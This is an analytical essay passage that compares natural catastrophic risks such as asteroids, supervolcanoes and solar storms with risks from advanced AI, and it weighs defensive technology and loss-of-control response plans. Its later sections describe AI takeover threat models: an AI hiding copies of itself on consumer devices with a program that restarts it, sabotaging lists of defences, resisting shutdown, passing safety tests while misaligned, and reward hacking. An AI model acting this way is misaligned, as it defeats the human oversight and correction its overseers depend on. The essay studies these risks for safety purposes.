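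Four scientists at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory proposed a way to prevent an eruption of the Yellowstone supervolcano, in the western United States, in a study submitted to the agency in 2015, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Why A Far-Fetched NASA Idea To Cool Yellowstone’s Supervolcano Would Never Work* (2024). Engineers would pump cold water down a borehole. The water would come back at about 350°C and could drive a power station. The magma would slowly cool and thicken until it could no longer rise. BBC Science Focus' *How to stop a volcano* puts the cost at $3.5 billion, about ten times that of DART, and the time needed at hundreds or even thousands of years.

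Solidifying 1,000 cubic kilometres of magma would mean removing roughly 7 × 10^20 joules of heat. Yellowstone already leaks about 6 gigawatts, according to the World Economic Forum's *NASA has a plan to prevent the Yellowstone Supervolcano erupting* (2017). If that leak balances the heat arriving from below and engineers drew off as much again, solidifying the magma would take nearly 4,000 years. Yellowstone has a major eruption only every few hundred thousand years, as The New Atlantis notes. If the world has one every 17,000 years, preventing Yellowstone's eruptions entirely would cut the global risk by only a few per cent.

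A botched attempt could make matters worse. Brian Wilcox, who worked on the study, warned that drilling into the top of the magma chamber might make the rock above it more likely to fracture and release harmful gases, according to IBTimes' *Nasa has a $3.5bn plan to avert the catastrophic eruption*. *Interventions may prevent or mollify supervolcanic eruptions* lists 64 other ideas, including piling soil or water on top of a volcano. Doing this for 1 to 15 years might delay an eruption by a century, but no one has tried it.

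### Solar storms and exploding stars

Extreme solar storms mainly endanger machines. The Sun throws out a cloud of magnetised gas, and when the cloud reaches Earth it drives currents through long power lines, which can damage transformers. The Carrington storm of 1859 disrupted telegraphs, and even stronger storms struck in 660 BCE, 775 and 994. *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) cites estimates that a storm as strong as Carrington comes once in 100, 150 or 500 years, which correspond to chances of about 63%, 49% and 18% per century. Some studies estimate that such a storm today would cause trillions of dollars in damage and take several years to recover from, although studies disagree widely.

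Nobody can stop a solar storm, but people can prevent much of the damage. Astronomers can see the cloud of magnetised gas that causes the storm leave the Sun, and even a fast cloud takes most of a day to reach Earth. The storm's severity depends largely on the direction of the cloud's magnetic field. Spacecraft about 1.5 million kilometres closer to the Sun than Earth is measure that direction, but only 10 minutes to an hour before the cloud arrives. Grid operators with a plan ready can use that time to protect vulnerable equipment, and spare transformers shorten the repairs.

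Stellar explosions are far rarer and far harder to survive. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give average intervals of 100 million years for dangerous supernovae, the explosions of dying stars, and 170 million years for dangerous gamma-ray bursts, intense beams of radiation. Astronomers can check whether nearby stars are likely to explode soon, and they know of none close enough to be a serious threat. A gamma-ray burst gives no warning, because its radiation travels as fast as the light that would reveal it. For now, the only protection against stellar explosions is their rarity. Baum notes that protecting Earth from them would take engineering on an astronomical scale.

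### Why asteroids are an easy case

Asteroids are unusually easy to defend against. Their motion is predictable, warning can come decades ahead, a simple push can deflect them, and thousands of harmless ones are available to practise on. Each of the other hazards lacks at least two of these advantages.

| Hazard | Can people predict it? | Warning | Way to stop it | Safe practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
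| Catalogued asteroid | Yes | Often decades | Small push | Yes, as with DART |
| Long-period comet | Roughly, once found | Months to a few years | Much larger push, or nuclear explosives | Yes, on passing comets |
| Very large eruption | Partly, but not its size | Days to months | Cooling the magma over centuries or longer | No, drilling is itself risky |
| Extreme solar storm | Its strength only at the last minute | Less than a day to a few days | None, but operators can protect grids | Yes, in weaker storms |
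| Gamma-ray burst | No | None | None | No |

These advantages also depend on one another. A small push is enough only because its effect has years to grow, and engineers can try again after a failure only if enough time remains. In the comet example there is too little time, so the same method falls far short even with an impactor about 70 times as heavy as DART.

### Food without sunlight

People can prepare to survive hazards that nobody can stop. A large impact, a very large eruption and a nuclear war would all reduce sunlight by filling the upper atmosphere with dust, sulphur or soot. Resilience is appealing because a food supply that does not depend on normal sunlight would help after any of them.

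Stored food would not last long enough. The world carries over roughly 850 million tonnes of grain from one year to the next. At 0.6 kilograms per person per day, which provides about 2,100 kilocalories, that would feed 8.2 billion people for less than six months.

Some food could come from factories instead. Certain bacteria turn natural gas into protein, and companies already sell them as animal feed. Enzymes or acids can break wood down into sugar. During the Second World War, Germany grew yeast for food on sugar made this way. Mushrooms grow on dead wood, and some seaweeds need much less light than wheat.

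These examples show that the methods work, but not that they could feed the world. People eat about 26 exajoules of food energy a year (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). If the bacteria captured a fifth of the energy in their gas, they would need about 130 exajoules of gas to supply all that food, which is most of the gas the world produces in a year. Turning a whole year's timber harvest into sugar might supply a third of the calories. People would need several of these foods at once, and most of the factories to make them do not exist yet.

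The factories would also depend on electricity, transport and trade, all of which a nuclear war could destroy. The largest impacts would rule out some of the foods too, including seaweed. Sagan and Ostro describe how, after the impact that killed the dinosaurs, light may have fallen too low for plants to make more energy than they use.

### What humanity's survival shows

Researchers can also put a ceiling on the total risk from nature without studying each hazard. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes bring the same small chance of extinction, *μ*, every year, the chance of surviving for *t* years is

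*e*^(−*μt*)

If the risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000 per year, humanity would have had only a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. If it were 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been 1 in 10, so the true risk is probably below that as well. Counting instead from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, lowers the upper limit of 1 in 87,000 to 1 in 870,000. Per century, the three limits are about 1 in 140, 1 in 870 and 1 in 8,700.

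The record might simply reflect luck, since nobody would be here to do the calculation if humanity had died out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with several models. If natural risks were high and the time a species needs to develop science varied by chance, the few species that succeeded would mostly have done so quickly, whereas humans took a long time. In the simplest model, correcting for luck raises the strictest ceiling, 1 in 14,000, by a factor of only about 1.2. The argument fails if science could hardly have developed any earlier than it did. The researchers find that implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

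Baum objects that humanity has changed, even if the hazards may not have. A Carrington-sized solar storm would not have harmed Stone Age people, but today it could black out whole regions. The last eruption a tenth the size of the largest was Tambora, in 1815. The volcanologist Mike Cassidy told the University of Birmingham that the population has since grown eightfold and trade more than fortyfold, which could make the world more vulnerable. Natural events could also trigger human-made disasters. Baum counts seven occasions between 1990 and 2018 when an asteroid or meteor impact prompted some military reaction, and fears that someone could mistake a similar event for a nuclear attack.

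Earlier civilisations did collapse, but Baum (2018), in *Resilience to global catastrophe*, points out that none had anything like today's population or global networks. For events that have never happened, such as the collapse of a global civilisation like today's, Baum uses a formula that puts the yearly probability at 1 divided by three times the number of years without the event. For 200,000 years without human extinction, that gives 1 in 600,000. For the roughly 140 years since the first public power stations without such a collapse, it gives 1 in 420, or more than 20% per century. A 140-year record is too short to rule out a high risk, though the second figure is not a forecast.

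Snyder-Beattie and colleagues make a strong case that nature alone is unlikely to kill everyone, though they acknowledge that their upper bounds apply only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen. Baum is right that their argument does not rule out the collapse of modern civilisation. But a collapse is an existential catastrophe only if humanity never recovers, and researchers disagree about how likely recovery would be.

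Even if Baum is right, the risk from these hazards is probably well below Ord's 1 in 10 for AI. If every eruption of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres ended civilisation for good, the risk would be only about 1 in 170 per century. Carrington-sized storms are more frequent, so they could pose a greater risk, but they would match Ord's figure only if about a tenth of them ended civilisation permanently, assuming they come once in 100 years, or just over half if they come once in 500. Humanity's long survival puts no upper limit on the risk from AI, because earlier generations never faced it.

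## The case that defensive technology can manage AI as well

To kill large numbers of people, an AI system would need some physical means, such as a virus, control of power stations, or the help of people it had misled. People can make each of these harder to use, whether the attacker is a person or an AI, even though nobody can catalogue future AI systems as astronomers catalogue asteroids. Several writers think such defences could keep the risk from AI low.

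### Buterin's defensive programme

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to speed up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that profit alone would not lead it in the right direction. He calls his programme d/acc, short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. "Decentralised" means that the defences should work even if the people or AI systems in charge turn out to be bad. Mass government surveillance, for example, could stop many attacks, but a bad government could use it against its own people.

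In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) pairs three ways an AI system might take over the world with three kinds of defence. It might hack computers, so programmers should write software they can prove is secure. It might release a plague, so cities need early warning and clean air. Or it might persuade people to trust it or distrust one another, so they need better tools for judging claims, such as Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X attach corrections to posts. He has put $40 million into secure hardware, biodefence and cybersecurity, according to iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad*.

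### A biological attack, step by step

Suppose someone uses an AI system to help design a virus that will start a pandemic. The attacker must still obtain the DNA, build the virus and release it, and the virus must then spread from person to person. Defenders only have to block one of these steps to stop the attack.

DNA-synthesis screening can stop an attacker from buying the DNA of a dangerous organism. Some companies make DNA to order from a sequence the customer sends. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is before shipping. Screening works only if every supplier does it, because an attacker could otherwise order from one that doesn't. It must also recognise a dangerous sequence that someone has split across several orders, or that an AI tool has rewritten to look different but do the same job.

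Health agencies can detect the virus earlier by looking for its genetic material in wastewater. If infections double every three days, finding the virus 15 days sooner lets the response begin five doublings earlier, when about one thirty-second as many people have caught it. For this to work, the tests must pick up a virus that nobody has seen before, and somebody must act on the result. An attacker could undo much of the gain by releasing the virus in 30 cities at once.

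Clean indoor air makes each infected person less likely to infect others. Buterin imagines an outbreak in 2042 that ends in two months. Most people do nothing special, because filters and ventilation already protect them, though about 60% put on a mask when a pocket air tester detects the virus and stay at home if they test positive.

A rough calculation shows why his story needs both measures. An outbreak shrinks only if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Suppose that number is 3 with no defences, and filters halve it to 1.5. If masks and staying at home then cut transmission by a further 60%, it falls to 0.6 and the outbreak dies out. The outbreak would keep growing if people took the same precautions without filters (1.2), or if they had filters but their precautions cut transmission by only 30% (1.05). For the filters to help this much, building owners would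 have to install them years in advance, and the virus would have to spread mainly through indoor air.

If screening stopped 90% of attacks, and detection and clean air together stopped 80% of the rest, only 2% would get through. This calculation assumes that an attack that beats screening is no more likely than any other to beat the later defences, but an intelligent attacker would try to design one that beats them all. Still, clean air would also protect people against influenza and natural pandemics, so it is worth having even if the danger from AI turns out to be small.

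### Who would build the defences

In one ending of *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, misaligned AI systems win the trust of their makers and the US government and then kill everyone with a bioweapon. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin argued that this outcome is "far from the slam-dunk" that the scenario describes. The scenario also has people curing cancer and even ageing by 2029, and he reasoned that a world with such good medicine would also have very good defences against disease. He added that if the strongest AI system could cover the world in factories by 2030, the second-strongest could fit the world's buildings with sensors, lamps and filters.

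Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that a rival company with a well-behaved superintelligence could foil any particular plan of attack. But in his scenario all the superintelligent systems are misaligned, and they would invent the defences. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, added in the same discussion that such systems could fail to produce defences that would stop them, or produce poor ones.

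Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might take power, was more hopeful. He suggested that a company could ask its AI system for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for their own list. If the system left out an excellent idea that the experts included, the company would have some evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo thought that the system could fund many impressive projects and omit only the few that mattered, and that people would never agree on what the omission meant.

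His objection is strong against defences that do not exist yet, but much weaker against filters that ordinary contractors install before any such AI system exists. People can build more defences beforehand if they have more time, and the two sides agree on this more than their exchange suggests. Kokotajlo accepts that slower AI progress would leave more room for defensive technology, and Buterin wrote that his own arguments become more compelling the longer that progress takes.

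Buterin called the shortage of time the most compelling objection to his original essay, and in 2025 he proposed two ways to gain more. One is legal liability, including for the owners of any equipment that an AI system hijacks to do catastrophic harm, which would give them a reason to secure it. The other is hardware that allows a pause. Chips for large data centres would run only if they received fresh signatures every week from three international bodies. Those bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two by withholding the signatures. Governments would have to agree to this, and chipmakers would have to build it in, well before the emergency.

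A pause of this kind would soon lose its effect if AI systems kept becoming more efficient. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) examined more than 5,000 openly available language models and found that the size needed for a given test score had fallen about tenfold in a year. If the computing power needed for a dangerous system fell as quickly, progress would cancel out a 90% cut after about one year and a 99% cut after about two. Buterin describes both liability and the pause as stopgaps.

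In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) has since argued against a plan that the writer Scott Alexander wants to keep as an option, in which safety-minded companies build the most powerful AI first and use the time their lead gives them to make it safe. Rival groups that each believe they are the good side could all reason this way. Buterin prefers distributed defences, cryptographic checks and international oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026). He claims only medium confidence in his views.

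### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect more time. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. New methods may appear quickly, but companies must then turn them into products, and other organisations must change how they work to use them. They expect people to stay in control throughout, and controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. They also consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

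*AI as Normal Technology* proposes stopping harm at the point where an attacker tries to use what an AI system has provided. A model that helps someone write an email cannot detect whether the email is part of a fraud, but the recipient's email filter may catch it. The paper also recommends stronger cybersecurity and screening purchases of materials for biological weapons. Most of the people blocking attacks would be those who already do so, such as security teams, DNA suppliers and regulators. For this to work, attacks must arrive slowly enough, or resemble old ones closely enough, for these people to keep up.

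Narayanan and Kapoor prefer this kind of resilience to nonproliferation, or restricting who can have powerful models. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. Narayanan has also argued, in slides for a World Bank conference, that nonproliferation makes shocks more sudden when they come, because if a restricted capability leaks after five years, defenders will have had no practice against weaker versions of it.

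The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control AI systems safely without first giving them the right goals. The second claim matters more for existential risk. They class catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative risk", meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is above zero. This uncertainty is a reason to gather evidence, as they recommend, but it does not justify treating the risk as zero in the meantime.

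### Has adoption been slow?

Most workplaces adopted AI slowly in 2026. A global PwC survey of workers found that 14% used generative AI daily and 6% used AI agents (Business Standard, *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed*). In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, 37% said that AI had contributed to their company's operating profit (Arab News, *The long road to a post-AI world*). The historian of technology Lee Vinsel concluded that people are adopting AI in the most normal way imaginable (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, 2026).

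Software and mathematics moved much faster. AI can now do basic coding without help, and Buterin illustrates the pace by comparing the chatbots of 2024 with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, expects AI research to follow mathematics. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he predicts much faster gains within a year or two as AI systems automate the work of improving AI. Narayanan and Kapoor are doubtful. In an August 2026 essay, which they list in *At a glance*, they reported early evidence from two case studies that agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. In a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected the main effects to take "decades, not months or years".

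Slow adoption of AI by offices and hospitals does little to slow an attacker, since a criminal with a capable model does not have to retrain staff or satisfy a regulator. It also does not prevent an agent from escaping during a test at an AI company. But similar delays hold back defenders, who must persuade millions of building owners to buy filters and thousands of companies to replace old software.

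Narayanan and Kapoor answered part of this in May 2026. They explained that their argument about jobs rests on slow diffusion, while their argument about misuse rests on resilience. They also warned that governments must invest heavily in resilience now or take harsher and less effective measures later. Their view of misuse therefore doesn't rely on attackers being slow, but it also means that slow adoption no longer guarantees time to build defences, so somebody has to build them deliberately.

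### Societal adaptation

Jamie Bernardi and colleagues propose a way to organise that work in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They define adaptation as reducing the harm from a given level of AI capability without changing the capability itself. Society can avoid a harmful use, defend against it once someone attempts it, or remedy the damage. In the biological example, screening DNA orders would help avoid an attack, clean air would defend against the spread, and vaccines and treatment would remedy some of the harm.

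Limiting what AI systems can do becomes harder as they get cheaper, because more people can build or run one. Puri estimated that a cluster of ten older data-centre chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would have enough computing power for disinformation, voice-cloning fraud and similar campaigns. The ordinary business and research tasks he examined needed more computing power than the attacks, so a limit low enough to stop the criminals would also stop legitimate users. These crimes are far less serious than human extinction, but the same difficulty would apply to any dangerous ability that could run on a small computer.

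Bernardi and colleagues cite road safety as a case of successful adaptation. Pedestrian deaths in the United Kingdom rose as cars spread and later fell, partly because of speed limits, but many people died before the limits took effect. A society can adapt this way to harms it can suffer repeatedly, but not to an existential catastrophe, which happens once. The researchers therefore want people to plan ahead rather than wait for society to adjust by itself.

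Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, doubts that people will build such defences. In 2025 he asked why nobody had built an AI system in advance to talk people out of delusions encouraged by chatbots. He also noted that governments did not shut down risky virus research even after Covid-19. His examples show that people often fail to build a defence in time, but not that building one was impossible. The asteroid search began only after a comet struck Jupiter, a harmless warning that was enough to prompt action.

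### Regaining control of an AI system

If prevention fails, people could still try to stop an AI system that is out of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides loss-of-control incidents into those where recovery is extremely costly and those where it is impossible. A response plan is useful only for the first group. For the second, Gruetzemacher recommends changing systems beforehand so that recovery would be possible, though costly, for example by giving power stations a physical off-switch that only people can operate. Defenders would then not need to outthink a superintelligence, because it too would be bound by the laws of physics.

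The right response also depends on whether the AI system is resisting. Trading programs that react to one another too quickly can cause an unintended crash, and the remedy is a circuit-breaker that disconnects them automatically and lets people restart them later. If an AI system works against its operators, people need to take deliberate steps and keep each one in force until they have checked that the danger is over. Gruetzemacher sorts the measures by severity.

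| Severity | Accidental loss of control | AI system that resists |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0, at most one data centre | Automatic off-switches, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolating the system |
| Class 1, some infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks | Cutting networks and computing power, with help from other countries |
| Class 2, widespread shutdown | Shutdowns across several countries at once | Turning off power and production despite catastrophic side effects |

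People would need to contain the threat first and then remove it. If they restored the networks too soon, they would face the same threat again. Gruetzemacher describes an AI system that hides pieces of itself on consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the system when reports suggest that the emergency is ending. One proposed remedy is a second AI agent that finds and removes the first, but it would probably need to be just as free of restrictions.

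The plan works only if someone notices the incident in time, and Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his framework. The authorities must also be able to reach the machines the AI system depends on. A Class 2 shutdown could cut off food, water and medical care for billions of people, so leaders might hesitate until it was too late. Reserves of food and medicine would make them more willing to act. Gruetzemacher thinks such preparations could also deter an AI system from attempting a takeover, since success would be less certain.

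Companies and regulators could install circuit-breakers soon and with little political difficulty, as stock exchanges and nuclear plants already have. Harsher measures, such as turning off the electricity, are untested, and Christiano argued in his November 2026 lectures that "just shut it down" is harder than it sounds. Launching a spacecraft to defend against an asteroid requires no such measures.

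### What sooner AI would do for natural risks

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that a superintelligence that did what people wanted could prevent asteroid impacts, eruptions and natural pandemics, or at least protect people from them. These are state risks, so the total risk grows with each year people go without such help.

The gain from hurrying is tiny, however. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from asteroids and comets at 1 in a million per century. Reaching such an AI system ten years sooner would therefore avoid about

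1/1,000,000 × 10/100 = 1/10,000,000

of risk, assuming that the risk is spread evenly over the century and that the AI system removes all of it. Ord's estimate for unaligned AI is 10%. If the hurry raised that to just 10.00001%, the benefit would be gone.

Including the other natural hazards changes the result very little.

| Risk that AI would remove | Chance per century | Avoided by arriving ten years sooner | AI risk at which the gain disappears |
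|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets (Ord) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 10.00001% |
| All natural causes (Ord) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10.001% |
| Very large eruptions, if every one ended civilisation for good | 1 in 170 | 1 in 1,700 | 10.06% |
| All causes except AI (Ord) | About 1 in 15 | About 1 in 150 | 10.7% |

The last row contains the strongest survival argument for developing AI quickly. It includes human-made dangers such as engineered pandemics, and these dangers make up most of the non-AI risk in Ord's total. But advanced AI might make some of them worse, as the biological example shows, and it would remove them only if the step to superhuman AI went well.

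Most defenders of speed care more about other benefits. Buterin points to a century of rising life expectancy and falling poverty, suggests that biotechnology might one day end ageing and disease, and calls the costs of even a decade's delay "incredibly high". About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent all those deaths, having it ten years sooner would save about 600 million people, or 7% of everyone alive. Someone who counted only people alive today could accept up to about 7 percentage points of extra extinction risk to get AI that much sooner. But preventing every death is a very generous assumption about what AI could do, and anyone who also gives weight to future generations would accept far less risk.

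Buterin regards AI as fundamentally different from other technologies and worth unusual care, and he does not conclude that AI companies should hurry. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says the world will need powerful AI to defend itself, including against rogue agents. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he adds that this need must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

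## The case that agentic AI is an opponent and not a hazard

Air filters, DNA screening and off-switches each block a particular route to disaster. If one route were blocked, a misaligned agent might look for another, which no asteroid can do. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith builds a detailed argument on this difference in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The damage from a plane crash or nuclear meltdown is passive. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. An AI system that worked to gain and keep power would be trying to defeat the people containing it. Germs and computer viruses are closer to such a system because they copy themselves, but they do not plan.

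In many AI failures, the system would not act as an opponent. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs the electricity grid for two towns and, because of a fault in its goals, supplies only one of them during certain storms. That could do serious harm, but engineers could switch the system off and repair it. The system would be far more dangerous if it broke into other computers to get more processing power or resisted attempts to remove it.

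### Why many goals would favour seeking power

Carlsmith is concerned with systems that combine advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. A planning system uses a model of the world to choose actions that serve its objectives. The system has strategic awareness if that model includes the effects of gaining or losing power over people. Such a system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it tried to stop people from switching it off.

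In this argument, power means anything that helps with a wide range of goals, such as money, energy, computing power or influence. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) repeats an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An agent whose only task is to fetch coffee cannot do so if somebody switches it off first, so staying on helps even with that task. Bostrom had earlier listed other steps that would help with most goals, including acquiring resources and preventing anyone from changing the agent's goal.

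We can think of an agent's power as the number of outcomes it can bring about. Suppose an agent can bring about 10 outcomes, and that with more resources it could bring about those 10 and 990 others. If its preferences among all 1,000 were random, there would be a 99% chance that its favourite was one of the 990. It would then do better with the extra resources, unless the drawbacks of getting them outweighed the gain.

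An agent may seek power without valuing it for its own sake. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that someone who wants only to stay safe may still seek power if others might attack and nobody else will help. They expect this tendency to be strongest in agents with ambitious goals and little supervision, since an agent with a simple task gains little from controlling its surroundings.

Carlsmith's full argument has six steps. By 2070, people will be able to build such systems, and they will have strong incentives to do so. Safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive. Some of the unsafe ones will seek power and do enormous damage, people will permanently lose control as a result, and that loss will be an existential catastrophe. He put the chance that all six steps hold at about 5% in 2021, and raised it to more than 10% a year later. The combined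 chance can be low even if each step is likely. Six steps at 60% each, for example, give a combined chance of just under 5%. Like Ord's 1 in 10, Carlsmith's figures are personal judgements.

### What intent means

Calling an AI system an opponent seems to imply that it wants something. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) suggests that people fear desire in a machine more than intelligence, and asks whether a machine can want anything. *Machine wanting* (2013) argues that a machine running on pure logic cannot want anything, because wants are physical things or events and no chain of logic ends in one.

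Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use the word differently. *Resources for Chapter 3*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), explains that an AI system "wants" an outcome if it reliably steers the world towards that outcome, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change, whether or not it has feelings.

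A thermostat shows a very weak form of this behaviour by keeping a house between, say, 70°F and 74°F in all weather. But *The Road to Wanting*, an essay on the same website, points out that if the thermometer sticks at 67°F, the heating keeps running. The thermostat cannot detect that its action has stopped working or search for a different one.

A chess program predicts its opponent's replies and searches for moves that lead to checkmate against any of them. Soares treats this as a kind of wanting in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. But a losing player can unplug the computer, and the program will do nothing to prevent it, because it models only the chessboard.

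A human saboteur in a factory takes the guards into account. If they lock a door, he tries a window. If they install cameras, he finds out where the cameras point, and he may work hard for months so that nobody suspects him. This is the kind of intent that matters to someone planning a defence. He is a strategic threat, meaning that his behaviour depends on what he knows or expects about the defence. He would be just as hard to stop if he felt nothing, so a machine could be an opponent even if *Machine wanting* is right.

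Skill at planning may not bring intent with it. A chatbot can write an excellent business plan without trying to make money, and Carlsmith excludes systems that only produce plans. But AI companies also want agents that carry plans out. In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith judged that existing agents already met many of his conditions for dangerous planning and motivation. Experiments are needed to show whether these agents also work against people who try to stop them.

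### Why a capable opponent is hard to contain

Carlsmith sees three unusual difficulties in making AI safe. First, developers train a large model until it performs well but often cannot explain how it does so, whereas engineers design a bridge part by part using physical principles they understand. Second, an AI system with the wrong goals may have a reason to pass its safety tests, while a plane has no goals that could affect its test results. Third, mistakes could grow in a way that a plane crash does not, because an escaped agent might copy itself and become harder to stop, like a virus from a laboratory. Carlsmith thinks a facility storing a virus that could kill nearly everyone should be able to withstand a nuclear attack, and that powerful AI may call for similar standards.

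Hendrycks and colleagues call power-seeking AI "uniquely adversarial" because an AI system might make backup copies of itself in case people shut some down, whereas oil spills do not resist containment. The phrase is fair as a comparison with accidents, but people have always had human adversaries. *AI safety mindset* compares the problem with computer security, where defenders must assume that an intelligent attacker will look for any flaw. Banks and armies cope with such attackers partly because the attackers are not much cleverer than the defenders.

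Yudkowsky and Soares expect superhuman AI to take that protection away. They argue that training is very unlikely to produce goals that remain compatible with human well-being once an AI system has more freedom than it had in training. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives their comparison with evolution. Early humans who sought energy-rich food were more likely to survive, so their descendants inherited a taste for sugar. Those descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet but contains no energy. Training an AI system to win people's approval might similarly leave it with a goal that has little to do with their welfare. The system could then harm people without hating them. People destroy the forests where orangutans live because they want the land, and Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that humans could likewise "die as a side effect".

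The two do not claim to know how an AI system would win. Nobody can predict the moves of Stockfish, a leading chess program, but anyone can predict that it will beat a human. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives its rating as 3700, compared with a human record of 2882. Under the standard rating formula, a player who is *D* points behind can expect to score

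1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

points per game. The gap is 818 points, so the best human in history would score about 0.9 points in 100 games. Stockfish does not understand every position better than every human, and an AI system might also win a struggle for control without being better at everything.

But chess players start with equal forces. In a conflict with AI, people would start with the power stations, the chip factories and the armies. A grandmaster would easily beat Stockfish if Stockfish had only a king and a few pawns. Smaller handicaps may not be enough. In 2020 another program, Komodo, beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura after starting two pawns down. The result would depend on how much of their advantage people had already given up, and they give up a little more whenever they let an agent use money, networks or laboratories. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even AI systems no cleverer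 than a moderately gifted human genius would win, because they could copy themselves, think faster and work without rest. This is more plausible for agents that already run much of the economy than for one confined to a single data centre.

### When resistance would pay

People can sometimes deter an opponent, which nobody can do with an asteroid. In 2025 Carlsmith conceded that his earlier account of incentives had been too vague. An agent may have some reason to seek power and still have better reasons not to. His example is an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system, but would then have to live on the run. In a simplified form, the theft is worth it to her if

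*p* × (*A* − *I*) − (1 − *p*) × *F* > *S*

Here *p* is her chance of success, *A* is how much she values the money, *I* is how much she dislikes the lying and stealing involved, *F* is how bad failure would be, and *S* is how much she values carrying on with her job.

Suppose *A* is 10, *I* is 3, *F* is 8 and *S* is 2. With a 50% chance of success, the left side is −0.5, so she stays honest. She would steal only if her chance of success rose above two in three. At 99%, the left side is about 6.9 and the theft is clearly worth it to her, although her motives haven't changed. If she disliked stealing much more, so that *I* was 9, she would stay honest even at 99%.

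A defence against an agent can work without being perfect if it makes success unlikely enough to deter the agent. Developers can also try to change what the agent values. Carlsmith notes that societies reduce crime both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. Neither approach works well against an AI system that could easily take over the world by many routes. Such a system would have little reason to fear failure and could probably find a route that avoided whatever it disliked doing, so it would need only a slight preference for taking over. Carlsmith thinks the case for expecting a takeover attempt is much less clear if the AI system lacks such an overwhelming advantage.

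### Would trained agents have such goals?

The calculation with 1,000 outcomes assumed a random goal, but developers do not pick goals at random. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* criticises the mathematical results offered in support of the link between goals and power. Carlsmith himself lists this link among the parts of his argument most likely to mislead. Training penalises visible attempts to seize power, and it might leave agents with a habit of never considering them, just as most people rarely consider murder when they make plans. An agent with a short deadline, such as ten minutes to finish a coding task, may also have no time to break into other computers, however useful they would be.

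Carlsmith doubts that such a habit would be easy to instil, because the agent would have to search widely for good plans while consistently overlooking one useful kind. Some jobs also last for years, such as helping a company grow or managing someone's retirement savings.

Other critics, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, trace human ambition to evolution, a history AI systems do not share. But Carlsmith's argument starts from the usefulness of power and does not depend on human nature. An agent without much ambition could still take power if it were easy to get. Most people, for example, never try to found a billion-dollar company because the likely reward is too small for the effort, but they would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

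The doubts about trained goals are strong for agents with short, modest tasks but weaker for agents that could run a company or a research project for years with little supervision. AI companies are trying to build agents of the second kind.

### People make AI

People choose how to train an AI system and whether to release it, unlike an asteroid's size or path, which nobody chooses. Carlsmith raises this point against the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species, because chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved. People could even eliminate the risk from superhuman AI by never building it, but they have no equivalent way to eliminate the risk from asteroids.

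However, developers have less control over the result than over the method. A coding model rewarded for passing tests may write a program that passes them but does nothing else, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect more intelligent agents to find more such loopholes.

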